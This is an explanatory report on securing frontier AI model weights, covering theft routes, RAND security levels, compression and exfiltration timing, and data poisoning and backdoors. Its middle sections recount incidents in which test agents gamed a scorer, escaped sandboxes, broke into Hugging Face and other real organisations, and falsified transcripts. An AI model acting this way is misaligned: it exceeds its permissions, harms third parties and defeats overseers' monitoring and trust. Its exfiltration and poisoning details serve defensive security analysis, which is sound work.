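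The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking, which covers the first four rows of the table. They disagreed much more about physical access, suppliers, human intelligence and unusual routes into networks, especially side channels and zero-days at scale. They also disagreed more about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers. Most agreed that nobody really knows how feasible the AI-specific attacks are. Opinions of model extraction ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible, so its low scores are a compromise. The experts agreed more about insiders, whom they generally considered a significant source of risk.

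### Following one theft from start to finish

Suppose a criminal group wants to steal a model that its developer offers only through an API. The group sends a researcher at the company a convincing message linking to a fake login page, and the researcher types in a password. A hardware security key could stop the theft here, because the group could not log in with the password alone.

If the login works, the group has the researcher's permissions and looks for a software flaw that would give it more. Installing updates promptly removes the known flaws. Limiting each employee's access to what their work requires also helps, because the account the group picked may then not give it access to anything useful.

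The group then finds an old copy of the weights saved on a research server during training. A developer that tracks its copies might have deleted this one months earlier. Encryption would make the file useless without the key, but some account or program must be able to decrypt the weights to run the model, and the group may target that account or program instead. Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights while the model runs, by keeping data encrypted or isolated as a chip processes it.

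Next the group has to get terabytes of data out of the building. Monitoring software may detect the unusual traffic, and a limit on outgoing data may slow the transfer enough for someone to intervene. This is the developer's last chance to prevent the theft. Afterwards the group needs only suitable computers and software to run the model, and it can train the model not to refuse requests.

A hardware key would not stop a bribed engineer, who would already have a valid login and a good reason to be on the research server. Tracking copies of the model, limiting who can reach them and monitoring outgoing data would still help.

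### What has happened so far?

Both leaks that RAND cites happened after the developer had given the weights to outsiders. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them publicly online. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of an older model. Neither leak began with a break-in at the developer, so better security on the companies' own servers would not have prevented them.

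Ding's case is closer to what security teams fear, but the files that led to his conviction held trade secrets rather than model weights. In November 2023, Russian state hackers began a patient intrusion into Microsoft by guessing the password of an old test account that had no second login check. They then read the email of senior executives and security staff, and Microsoft did not detect them until January 2024. RAND counts Microsoft among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

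The news reports that followed Bengio and colleagues' finding of no confirmed weight theft do not establish one either. In autumn 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman who represents Silicon Valley, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to get at their weights. Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story in French translation, mentions "few" known cases of malicious actors stealing weights but does not name any. The security assessments in Daily Sabah's story warn that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are exposed to state hackers, which is different from saying that hackers have taken them. (People are no longer the only intruders, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, triggering ‘unprecedented’ breach* illustrates.)

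### Is the lack of a known theft reassuring?

A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. If nobody notices, the developer carries on as before, and the public record looks the same as if there had been no theft.

How much the record should reassure anyone depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Let *p* be the probability that someone has stolen a frontier model, before we take the record into account, and *d* the probability that the public would have heard about it by now. If no confirmed report exists, the probability of a theft becomes

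*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*].

For illustration, we can start with a 30% probability that a model has been stolen. The lack of reports lowers that to about 4% if nine in ten thefts would come to light, but only to about 26% if two in ten would.

The value of *d* depends on the thief. A criminal who sells a model widely or posts it online is likely to attract attention, so the record is fairly good evidence that nobody has done this with a current closed model. A state agency that uses the model itself has good reason to keep the theft secret. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about never became public. Outsiders cannot check this claim, but an earlier RAND study offers some support. It found that five years typically pass between when an exploit developer discovers a zero-day and when somebody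 else detects it.

There are also reasons to think a theft would become known. Moving terabytes leaves traces, and developers have strong reasons to look for them. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes distillation campaigns to six China-based firms, which would have had less reason to run them if they already had the weights. But a government that had stolen a model might not share it with companies. None of this is evidence that a theft has occurred, but the absence of known thefts is weak evidence about the attackers who would be hardest to catch.

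### Changing a model instead of stealing it

Some attackers would rather secretly change a model and have the developer keep using it. RAND's 38 vectors do not cover this kind of tampering. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. The simplest kind of subversion gives the model a political slant, which evaluators can find by asking enough political questions. A more dangerous kind adds a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a certain trigger. For example, a coding model might write insecure software only for government projects.

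Attackers can poison pre-training data without breaking into anything, because much of it comes from public websites. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The number needed hardly changed with the size of the model, even though the larger models trained on more data. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a small number may work on language models of any size. This is an extrapolation, because the largest model tested had less than a tenth as many weights as GPT-3.

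Evidence from outside the laboratory is more limited. In *Why securing AI model weights isn't enough*, a post for the newsletter The Substrate, Banerjee describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator accidentally gave xAI's Grok 4 a backdoor. Grok's training data included posts from X, where Pliny had shared so many prompts for defeating safeguards that typing his name after an exclamation mark removed the model's safeguards. Banerjee wrote that he knew of no evidence that Pliny had deliberately poisoned public code, but *AI Integrity* describes a case in which Pliny put malicious text into public code that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. It cites an account that Pliny co-wrote, so independent confirmation would be useful.

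Propaganda seems to have been less effective. Russia's Pravda network of about 150 websites has published millions of articles that seem designed for AI companies' web crawlers, but Banerjee found no good evidence that these articles had changed a model through its training. In a preliminary study, only 5% of chatbot answers repeated the disinformation, and chatbots referred to Pravda sites almost only when answering narrow questions on which little reliable information existed. The researchers thought the chatbots were filling gaps in credible coverage. Attackers who plant text online cannot control whether it survives the developer's filters, and later training may remove its effect.

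An insider can do more in post-training, where most data come from private sources. Anthropic researchers trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared and then write vulnerable code, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A filter might catch training examples that contain both the trigger and the bad code, but some methods avoid such obvious clues. In another Anthropic experiment, a model told to prefer owls produced lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too, although the numbers had no apparent connection with owls. This works only if both models share a base model, so an attacker would need a compromised version of the developer's own model. Researchers at Truthful AI and MATS fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. No single fact identified him, but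 the model took on his persona and became broadly misaligned.

Attackers can also tamper with the finished weights. Crude changes, such as setting many weights to zero or adding random noise, are easy to spot if the developer compares the model with earlier saved versions. Banerjee suspects that some companies are too rushed to check. More seriously, an intruder with access to the deployment servers could replace the whole file with a poisoned model. Customers would then be using the attacker's version even if the developer's training data was clean.

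Code is a third target, and the same break-in can lead to both theft and tampering. RAND cites a 2010 *Wired* report that hackers who broke into Google had been able to alter source code. Code from outside a company can also be compromised. Someone once added a malicious component to a test version of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, and it extracted sensitive data from the computers that installed it. A similar component could presumably have changed how a model was trained.

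It is unclear how much damage a backdoor could do. If it responds to something common, such as any American software project, testers will probably find it before release, which is why Banerjee doubts his own scenario of this kind. If it responds only to one obscure phrase, it is easier to hide but affects few users, though a spy could partly get around this by planting the phrase in systems that matter. Banerjee worries most about future models that pursue an attacker's interests in every situation, without any trigger. He thinks current models lack the abilities for this. He is also unsure whether training can reliably instil such a loyalty and whether other people would struggle to detect it, and the danger depends on both.

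### Why doesn't secrecy prevent tampering?

Measures that protect a model's weights from theft don't always prevent tampering. Keeping the weights confidential and limiting outgoing data won't stop someone from poisoning a public website used for training, or an employee from misusing their permission to edit the training data. Some measures work against both theft and tampering, especially strict control over who can log in and what they can change. Keeping data filters secret also helps a little, since attackers who know how a filter works can write text that passes it.

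The best-known precedent for sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel. It destroyed Iranian centrifuges by changing their settings while the operators saw normal readings. The attackers had an advantage because the operators didn't notice the changes, and keeping the centrifuge designs secret would not have alerted anyone.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers secure the computers they use for training and deployment, keep auditable records of where their data came from, test the finished model for hidden behaviour, and monitor it in deployment in case the other checks have failed. They consider all four defences underdeveloped.

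Some of these defences require more knowledge of the model than others. Checking a file's digital fingerprint works for any kind of network. But if the model was poisoned during training, the approved file is already compromised and its fingerprint will match. Finding the problem then requires investigating how the model behaves. Banerjee suggests running the whole training dataset through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour, which should reveal both the backdoor and its trigger. This would take a lot of computing and would work only if nobody had altered the stored data since training. The testers might also need to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

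## What can security do when the AI system is the attacker?

An AI agent that a developer is training or testing already works on the developer's computers, so unlike a human thief, it doesn't have to get into their systems before stealing or changing anything. It often has valid credentials and can use whatever tools the developer has connected to it. If it starts doing things that nobody asked for, the security team faces something close to an insider threat.

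### How far does the comparison with an insider go?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents started with access that OpenAI had given them, as a human insider might. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents that were supposed to work separately had all received the same credential for an internal server that supplied software packages. They used it to leave messages for each other on the server, which at first required no hacking.

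The comparison is less helpful when it comes to deterrence. Linwei Ding's conviction may make another engineer think twice, but a company can't count on any such threat to restrain a model. It can't check a model's references or criminal record either. (It can test the model beforehand, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during such a test.)

Agents also work faster than people. OpenAI's agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of linked computers) in under 13 hours.

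Large numbers of agents are a particular problem if they can share what they find. If 100 agents each have an independent 1% chance of getting past an obstacle, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, and the others can then use its method. The true figure would probably be lower, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Human insiders rarely pose this problem, since few companies have a hundred dishonest employees trying to get past the same obstacle.

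It can be hard to give an agent narrow permissions. A payroll clerk has no reason to install software or probe a network, so a security team can forbid both. But an agent in a hacking test has to run code it chooses and attack something, so its normal work is hard to tell from misbehaviour.

In other ways an agent is easier to police than a person. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and the developer can read it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote very explicitly in this reasoning about trying to deceive the automated graders. A developer can also stop every copy of a model that runs on the developer's own computers, if someone notices the problem in time.

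### Three events that are easy to confuse

An agent may access other organisations' systems without permission, as happened at Hugging Face. Those organisations are then the victims, and the developer may be the last to find out.

Sometimes an agent alters its own environment, for example by giving itself more privileges or changing the record of what it did. This may cause no harm outside the company, but it weakens the controls the developer relies on.

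Self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems, would be the hardest to undo, as with any theft of weights. A model would need more than internet access to do this. An agent's commands usually run in a sandbox on a different machine from the one that holds the weights, so an agent that escapes the sandbox may still be unable to read the weights file.

### What happened at Hugging Face?

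OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. For each task, an agent has to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran them without the filters that block dangerous requests from customers. Two models took part in the break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never meant to release. The research model did most of the damage.

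The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software through an internal package server that could reach the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws in this server and used it to make connections they could not make themselves. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. The table summarises the sequence of events in OpenAI's technical report.

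| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a note on the package server, during a training run, asking for a missing file | No response reported |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package server | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the package server | Staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
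| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Security staff rebuilt it, removed the shared credential and let tests resume |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No response reported |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July |
| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI followed up an alert, stopped the tests, found the link to Hugging Face and disclosed it |

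Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest account of the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They did the work for METR, which evaluates AI models, together with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack.

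Most of the agents on the board seem to have had tasks they could not solve. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

OpenAI (2026) first explained the break-in as an attempt to steal test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues attribute it mainly to the agents' wish to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They attacked Hugging Face because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the break-in could not have gained them anything.

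This explanation is based on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, which is much better evidence than outsiders usually get. But the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts and gave OpenAI the right to redact unpublished information. They report that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

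At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

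The damage to customers appears to have been small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the intruder tampered with public models or datasets. According to the security company Elastic, Hugging Face later found that the only customer content the agents accessed was solutions to ExploitGym and a related test, in five datasets. The agents also got into four accounts on other services, using credentials that other people had accidentally published.

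Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it, and for several days neither did OpenAI. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, treats this ignorance as one of the main findings. She also notes that OpenAI hasn't published the exact prompt it gave the agents, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how far the agents strayed from their instructions.

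### What did OpenAI change?

OpenAI shut down the research model and encrypted its weights. It also removed the package server from the affected research environment and, at first, blocked all outgoing connections from it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.

OpenAI's longer-term plan puts high-risk work behind two separate layers of network isolation, so that one compromised service should no longer give an agent a way out. The company now requires automated monitoring of written reasoning in all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm.

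According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after studying this incident and improving its methods for recognising the behaviour involved. A new kind of misbehaviour might be harder to spot. In June, the company did get an alert, which its staff investigated without stopping the test.

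### What did Anthropic find in its own tests?

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, models broke into the systems of a total of three real organisations.

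The test machines had a working internet connection, so these agents didn't have to escape from anything. Anthropic and Irregular, a company that provided the test environment, had misunderstood each other about its settings. The prompt told the models that they had no internet access and were in a simulation.

Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the six runs. Its fictional target shared a name with a real company's website, and the model attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so it was available. At one point the model correctly reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model scanned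 about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic cautiously suggests that newer models may behave better, but acknowledges that three incidents under different conditions are not an experiment. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The false prompt at least partly supports this view for Mythos 5 and the research model. It supports the view less well for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that its target was real.

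The more worrying detail for a security team is that the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions. The models had used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, so stopping them didn't require the best defences.

### Did any weights leave?

There is no report that the models exfiltrated themselves. Anthropic states outright that Claude did not do so in any of its three incidents. OpenAI's account does not mention any weights leaving its systems, and the efforts it describes concerned test tasks and access to computers, but it does not explicitly state that no weights left.

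An explicit finding would be useful because, on 19 July, agents with administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster also reached credentials for a service that stores the company's secrets. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this part of the incident, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's account. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings. Hugging Face also holds private models for its customers, but the agents took none of them if test solutions were the only customer content they accessed.

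### Could a model copy itself and keep running?

A model would need more than a copy of its weights to keep running outside its developer's control. In *RepliBench* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, divided the problem into four parts: obtaining money and computers, copying out the weights, starting the model on a new machine, and keeping it running there. The institute built 20 families of tasks around these skills and tested five frontier models on them.

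Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed best. It had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine when the Institute counted only the hardest versions. The models could rent cloud computers and copy out weights that had simple protection, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up lasting copies. The Institute concluded that they did not pose a credible threat of self-replication.

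Separate tests of this kind could overstate or understate the danger. A model that can do each part may still fail to do them all in a row, and nine failed attempts on a real network might alert somebody. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now an old model, and in the Hugging Face incident newer ones found credentials, broke into well-run systems and kept control of them for days.

The agents did not have to move terabytes of weights or find enough specialised chips to run a frontier model, and both remain serious obstacles. A small model would be much easier to move and run, but it would probably also be less capable of carrying out the break-in.

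### Which ordinary measures still work?

Limits on outgoing traffic work against both human intruders and AI agents. On 9 July, network controls blocked one of OpenAI's agents from connecting to the internet, but it got out through the package server, a route a human intruder could also have used. This failure is a reason to apply the limits to every service an agent can reach.

The same goes for least privilege, which means giving each user only the access their work requires. OpenAI had given many agents one shared credential, and in June the agents used it to gain administrator access. Removing the credential was sensible but came too late to be enough, since the agents soon found ways to use the server without it.

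Logs are useful only if they are accurate and somebody acts on them. Wijk and colleagues report that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts to make it look as though they had run different commands. But OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. Whatever explains the difference, a developer has good reason to keep its main records where agents can't write to them. Hugging Face used its own AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it says would normally take days.

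Hugging Face first tried commercial models for that work, but their filters, designed to prevent human misuse, blocked the attack data because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to an open-weight model on its own computers. The attackers were not blocked in this way because OpenAI had turned the filters off.

Several other security habits assume a human opponent. Defenders often start by asking what a thief would find valuable, but few would have guessed that hundreds of agents would attack Hugging Face over a scoring rule that OpenAI had not implemented. Companies also hope that an honest colleague will report a dishonest one. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but none of this alerted OpenAI's staff to the attack in time.

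Ending an agent's run may not end the attack. On 19 July, agents based on a different research model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. Human attackers also leave tools behind, but they usually plan to come back for them, whereas the second group of agents came across the material during its own test.

### Does the agent's design matter?

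Like guarding a file, blocking connections doesn't depend on an agent's goals. OpenAI could have closed the route through the package server without knowing why its agents were trying to reach the internet.

But the company did have to know what its agents' tools connected to. The agents needed to install software, and OpenAI underestimated what they could do with that permission. Its judgement of the risk depended on the models' abilities, which the test was supposed to measure. A cautious developer would therefore build the sandbox to contain a more capable model than it expects to test.

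The instructions and software around the model also affected its behaviour. When OpenAI repeated the test with the system prompt and harness from its commercial products, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. These experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI ran them itself. Even a rare behaviour can also become likely when a developer runs many agents. If one agent in 10,000 misbehaves, a developer that runs 30,000 should expect about three cases.

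Monitoring depends more than other security measures on how the AI system is designed. OpenAI is placing much of its confidence in software that reads its models' written reasoning, which works only as long as the models write out their reasoning and it reflects what they are about to do. If a future architecture did most of its reasoning internally, the network controls would still work, but the monitor would have little to read except the agent's actions.

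## How do the defences work, and how much time do they buy?

A model that serves customers has to stay connected to the internet, so most defences against theft make the weights harder to reach or slow their transfer out to give someone time to notice. RAND's benchmarks group more than a hundred measures into security levels, each of which includes everything in the levels below it. The table lists the measures that protect the weights most directly.

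| Problem | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten copies | Weights on servers only; controls on stray copies | A few centrally managed locations | Physically separate storage | Isolated network or secure weight module |
| Too many people with access | Only staff who need it, with hardware security keys | At most 100, 50 or 20 people, depending on the kind of access | Outside connections only through simple special-purpose hardware | Nobody works on the system alone |
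| Harmful changes by one person | Permanent log of sensitive actions | Two people approve changes to sensitive code | A wait of at least 24 hours for changes to the code that handles the weights | As SL4 |
| Data leaving | Encryption in transit | For some research access, less than 1% of the weights' size a year | Hardware limit on all connections, such as 5% a year | At most 50 GB a month from the isolated network |
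| Compromised suppliers | Security review of each supplier | Suppliers with access must be as secure as the developer | Only vetted programs on sensitive devices | Software from in-house teams or extremely reliable sources |
| Unknown flaws | No requirement | Two independent layers | Four | Eight |

### Fewer copies and fewer people

The thieves in the earlier example found an old copy of the weights on a research server. At SL2, researchers may still copy weights between servers, as long as the company prevents or finds copies that break its rules. At SL3, they can't make copies of their own. RAND considers centralising the weights critical because many other controls depend on it. For example, a company can only limit access to copies it knows about.

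SL3 limits how many people can have each kind of access to the weights. Up to 100 may run their own code on the weights through a channel with limited output, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Letting more people use the weights without being able to read them would resolve part of this disagreement.

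### How can staff use weights they can't read?

Most employees can send the model text and get text back, as customers do. Researchers who train or study the model need more access, and RAND suggests several ways to provide it.

One defence is an interface that allows only a few fixed operations. A researcher could submit inputs, receive the results from the model's final layer and send back corrections for training, all without seeing the weights. The security team has to examine each operation, because some that look harmless can leak the weights. For example, if a function returned one weight at a time, anyone who called it often enough could copy the whole model.

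Researchers who want to run arbitrary code can upload it to a server that accepts almost anything but returns very little. RAND mentions limiting the output to 400 kilobytes an hour, or to one gigabyte a month for each researcher. At one gigabyte a month, a single researcher would need 83 years to smuggle out a one-terabyte model. But RAND also mentions 50 accounts as a possible maximum, and together these could take out 600 gigabytes a year. RAND's example of an overall limit is 1% of the size of the weights a year, which is only 10 gigabytes for this model. To stay within that limit, a developer would have to set smaller quotas or allow fewer accounts.

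For the most flexible work, staff can enter a room with an isolated network and read the weights freely, but they can't bring electronic devices in or out. This protects the weights because nobody can memorise or write down much of a terabyte. According to RAND, popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of how a network works inside) gives full access to the weights, so it fits none of these arrangements. Developers would have to change how they work, which is one way strong security can slow research.

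### Approval, isolation and suppliers

An intruder who takes over one employee's account shouldn't be able to do much with it. At SL3, at least two people have to approve any change to sensitive code. Copying the full weights requires approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. An attacker with access to two employees' computers could still propose a change and approve it overnight, so SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours in which colleagues can see the change and block it. These rules should also hinder an AI agent that has an employee's permissions, as long as the second approver isn't another copy of the same model.

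At SL4, the weights stay in a protected setup, which may be one server or a whole data centre. Staff remove cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi parts from the machines and seal the USB ports, with epoxy if necessary. The remaining connections pass through hardware too simple to run arbitrary programs. RAND also recommends testing the isolation from inside, with a program that constantly tries to copy itself and reach the internet. At SL5, weights that aren't in production use stay on a network with no outside connection.

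The rules on suppliers address cases like the Target break-in, which began with a contractor. SL4 also calls for the SLSA Level 3 standard, which helps verify how software was built. RAND warns that this is far from a guarantee. The standard doesn't cover the other programs that the software relies on, or rule out malicious code that the supplier inserted on purpose. Popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because they rely on so many other programs.

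### What do independent layers add?

Well-resourced attackers know of security flaws that nobody else does, so RAND wants some layers of defence to hold when others fail. It counts a layer as independent only if the security team believes that layer would stay secure after an attacker had defeated all the others. Testers examine each layer on its own, and if any layer fails, they treat the whole system as having failed.

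Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of defeating each layer, and the chances are independent. Two layers reduce the risk to 1%, four to 0.01% and eight to one in 100 million. These figures are far too low, because real layers share staff, suppliers and hardware. If there is a 1% chance that a single event, such as the theft of an administrator's credentials, defeats every layer at once, the risk cannot fall below 1% however many layers the developer adds.

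### How long does it take to move the weights?

If an intruder does reach the weights, the size of the file becomes the main obstacle. The transfer time is

time = (number of weights × bits per weight) ÷ (compression factor × transfer rate).

A model with one trillion weights at 8 bits each takes up 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte. Transferring it takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, and about 93 days at one megabit (a million bits) per second. If the thief first shrinks the file to a tenth of its size, the slower transfer takes about nine days. The table also includes a rate of 5% of the file per year, which is RAND's example for SL4.

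| Transfer rate | No compression | Tenfold | Hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days | 22 hours |
| 5% of the file per year | 20 years | 2 years | 73 days |

Delay helps only if somebody notices the theft and acts. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for investigating a severe alert would be short enough to interrupt a 2.2-hour transfer, but not a 13-minute one. RAND suggests improving the odds of an early alert with decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has any reason to use. But many experts believe decoys are ineffective.

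In 2024, RAND advised developers to plan for compression by assuming that a thief needs only 4 bits per weight, and to set limits as if the file were at least ten times smaller than it is. For some models, even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous abilities.

Even at the most secure level, SL5, RAND's benchmark lets up to 50 gigabytes a month leave the isolated network, so a thief could fit a tenfold-compressed copy of the example model into two months' allowance. The protection at this level comes mostly from the people who have to review and approve everything that leaves.

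### How far can a thief shrink a model?

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines how compression affects limits like these. A thief can compress a model much more than a company preparing it for everyday use, because the company needs it to run efficiently straight away, while the thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it after the theft.

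The researchers conclude that a thief could shrink a model 16 to 100 times with little loss in performance, cutting the time needed to steal it from months to days. Their best-supported result, at the low end of that range, comes from compressing a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight. After repair, the model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 56.5% for the original. The paper calls this a 16-fold reduction, but it is about 14-fold if the original used 16 bits per weight.

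A model with seven billion weights did worse: its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, though the researchers gave it only a twentieth as much training to repair the damage. The most extreme figure, 160-fold, comes from Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion weights, and refers to how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. Brown and colleagues did not fully evaluate that model, so it isn't clear how well it would still work.

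The size of the reduction also depends on the weights' original precision. Compressing 8-bit weights to 1.15 bits is only a sevenfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would leave 0.8 bits per weight, which is between two settings that the researchers tried on the model with 1.5 billion weights. The model scored 54.9% at one setting and 48.4% at the other. The nine-day figure is therefore plausible if frontier models compress about as well as this very small one. Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models compress better, but they didn't test a frontier model.

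### Would the theft succeed before anyone noticed?

Brown and colleagues also made a simple model of a theft. An intruder already controls the servers and can read the unencrypted weights. The developer inspects outgoing traffic, so the intruder has to hide the weights in ordinary replies to fake customer accounts. This takes

*T* = (*M* × *c*) ÷ (*E* × *N* × *s*) days,

where *M* is the size of the model in bits, *c* is the fraction left after compression, *E* is the number of bits each user receives per day, *N* is the number of fake accounts and *s* is the share of each reply that can carry hidden data. If the developer has the same chance *p* of detecting the theft each day, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ.

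The researchers chose figures meant to resemble a theft of GPT-4: 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, up to 200,000 fake accounts among 100 million daily users, hidden data in up to a tenth of the output, and a 0.1% chance of detection per day. They assumed 32-fold compression, which they call extreme. The table shows the results of their formulas with the number of fake accounts and the hidden share at their maximum.

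| What each user receives per day | Time without compression | Chance of success | Time with 32-fold compression | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 0.2% | 188 days | 83% |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 99.4% | 4.5 hours | over 99.9% |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | over 99.9% | 7 minutes | over 99.9% |

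The type of output matters even more than compression here, so Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the software that produces images and speech. The language model's servers would then need to send out little more than text.

The weakest part of the model is the 0.1% daily chance of detection, which is an assumption. If the chance were 1% per day, theft of the compressed weights through text alone would succeed 15% of the time instead of 83%, but theft through text and images would still succeed 96% of the time. The daily chance also stays constant in the model, however much the intruder does. The model leaves out the computing needed to compress the weights on the developer's own servers, which someone might also notice.

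### Can developers make the weights themselves harder to steal?

Brown and colleagues tried extra training to make a small model's weights harder to compress, but this increased the difficulty by only 3–10%. They also examined a scheme that regularly rearranges the weights without changing what the model does, so that fragments stolen on different days no longer fit together. They showed that a thief can undo the rearrangement and easily made one layer usable again, though recovering a whole model seemed much harder.

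Their preferred defence is a watermark, a hidden code in the weights that records where and when the developer made the copy. Computing it for one layer took a tenth of a second, and the researchers could still read it without errors after further training. They didn't test whether a thief could remove it deliberately. A watermark doesn't slow a theft down, but it helps a developer prove that a model is stolen and trace the leak, though only if the developer can examine the stolen weights. A state agency would be very unlikely to allow that.

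### Why not slow everything down?

RAND's experts had a heated debate about limits on a model's output. Some thought the limits could prevent theft without significantly restricting legitimate use, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use. Both sides have a point when the model serves many customers.

Under the 5% limit, a protected setup with a one-terabyte model can send out 50 gigabytes a year, or about 137 megabytes a day. In the text-only scenario of Brown and colleagues, each user receives 30 kilobytes a day, so one setup could serve about 4,600 people. That allowance is generous if the setup is a single server, but a service with 100 million daily users would need about 22,000 such setups, each with its own allowance. A thief who controlled one setup would need 20 years to get the weights out, but only about a week if they controlled 1,000 and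 took a different part of the file from each. Since the setups would probably run the same software, a flaw in one might well exist in all of them.

### Can a developer spot stolen data in ordinary answers?

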